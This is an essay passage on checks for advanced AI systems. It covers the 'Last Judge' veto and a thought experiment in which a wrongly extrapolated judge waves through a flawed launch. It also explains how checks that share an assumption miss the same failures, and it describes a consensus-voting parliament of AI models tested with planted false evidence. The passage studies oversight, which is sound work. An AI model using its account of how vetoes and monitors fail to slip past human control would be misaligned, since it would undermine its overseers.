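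Yudkowsky also doubts that people in the past should be able to veto the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects that something about any good future will horrify people today, so a judge's horror may not mean that the future is bad. He imagines a judge who sees bereaved parents in the predicted future, reads the wise moral arguments for what happened to their children, and has to decide whether to shut everything down. He doesn't think he would get ten such decisions right. He leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary and warns that setting one up safely would be hard.

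A judge with today's values might block moral progress. Designers could avoid this by extrapolating the judge as well, so that someone wiser makes the decision. But then the judge comes from the same kind of procedure they are supposed to check.

### When the judge shares the mistake

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines this version. Suppose the designers extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto over the AI's launch. Their procedure rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is, so it extrapolates something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The result is intelligent enough to understand exactly what went wrong. It dislikes the AI's goal, but it approves the launch because it knows that it didn't come from a human and is deeply uncomfortable about overruling a project that humans started.

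Nobody else stops the launch either. Steve doesn't see the flaw, or he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI understands the whole situation, but the faulty definitions determine its goal, so it has no reason to object.

Designers might try to prevent such cases by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. This resembles the test of whether Ana accepts the way the assistant models her, but the essay argues that it can make matters worse. The requirement favours minds like Dave, an imagined mind who approves of a procedure only if the result is Dave. If every reasonable extrapolation of Steve would reject a procedure that favours Daves, the requirement excludes all of them, and Dave may end up representing Steve because Steve would object to him.

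The requirement that the judge approve of the procedure also removes judges who understand a flaw that the procedure shares with the AI's goal. Suppose the procedure could turn Steve into any of 100 equally likely minds, and 70 of them would see such a flaw and veto the launch. The requirement disqualifies those 70 for disapproving of the procedure, so the chance of a veto falls from 70% to zero. The designers would see a judge who endorses both the procedure and the goal, and couldn't tell that they had filtered out the objections.

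The best reply is that a veto can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. The essay accepts this and argues only against relying on the Last Judge. It compares the judge to a seat belt, which helps a sensible driver but endangers one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. A careful team might also disable it after several vetoes, believing it is broken and fearing that a rival is about to launch something worse.

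How much the judge's veto helps depends on how people respond to having it. Suppose 20% of designs have bad values and the judge catches half of them. If a team attempts 100 launches, the judge cuts the number of bad ones from 20 to 10. But if the team would have attempted only 40 launches without a judge, 8 would have been bad. This judge leads to more bad launches if confidence in it more than doubles the number of attempts.

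### Two checks that miss the same failures

Designers often add more checks to make up for weak ones, but this helps less when the checks share an assumption. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared assumption, such as the belief that Ana's past orders reflect her tastes, both checks miss those same failures, and together they miss about 8%.

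In general, let $m$ be the share of failures that each check misses and $s$ the share that all of them miss because of the common assumption. If their other misses are independent, $k$ checks together miss

$$s + (1-s)\left(\frac{m-s}{1-s}\right)^k$$

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.001% |

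A weaker check that doesn't share the assumption can therefore be more useful than another strong check that does. If the third check misses 30% of failures, independently of the first two, all three miss only 2.4% of them. Asking Ana a brief question in a quiet hour may add more than another sophisticated analysis of her orders.

Designers can estimate how often two checks miss the same failures by planting failures and counting how many get past both. With 1,000 planted failures, two independent checks that each miss 100 should have about 10 misses in common. If they miss the same 80, they probably share an assumption. But designers can plant only failures they have thought of, and the most dangerous shared assumption may be one that nobody has noticed.

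Dale and Saad try to build in independence from the start. They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks and different views on evidence, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member should then be less likely to mislead the rest. To test a parliament, they would give it false evidence that evolution led people to believe early death is bad, for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. A parliament that acts only by consensus passes the test if at least one member votes no.

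The simplest version of Dale and Saad's parliament uses three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, each trained further to adopt a different philosophy. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with reward models suggest that these copies may not be independent enough, because reward models with the same pretraining shared mistakes that further training didn't remove. Dale and Saad also warn that members who debate before voting may fall into groupthink or strike deals. Voting without debate reduces that risk but makes the parliament's reasons harder to follow.

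Requiring agreement also blocks good decisions. If three members each wrongly reject 10% of good proposals, independently of one another, requiring consensus blocks 27% of them. That may be acceptable when waiting is safe, but Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach is much less appealing for tasks such as driving on a highway, where doing nothing can be dangerous.

Reviewers with different moral philosophies may still be too similar to catch each other's mistakes. Ana, the examiner and a living Last Judge all have human values, and an AI parliament trained on human writing learns much of its morality from humans too. If natural selection has distorted human values in the same way for everyone, all of these reviewers could approve the same mistake.
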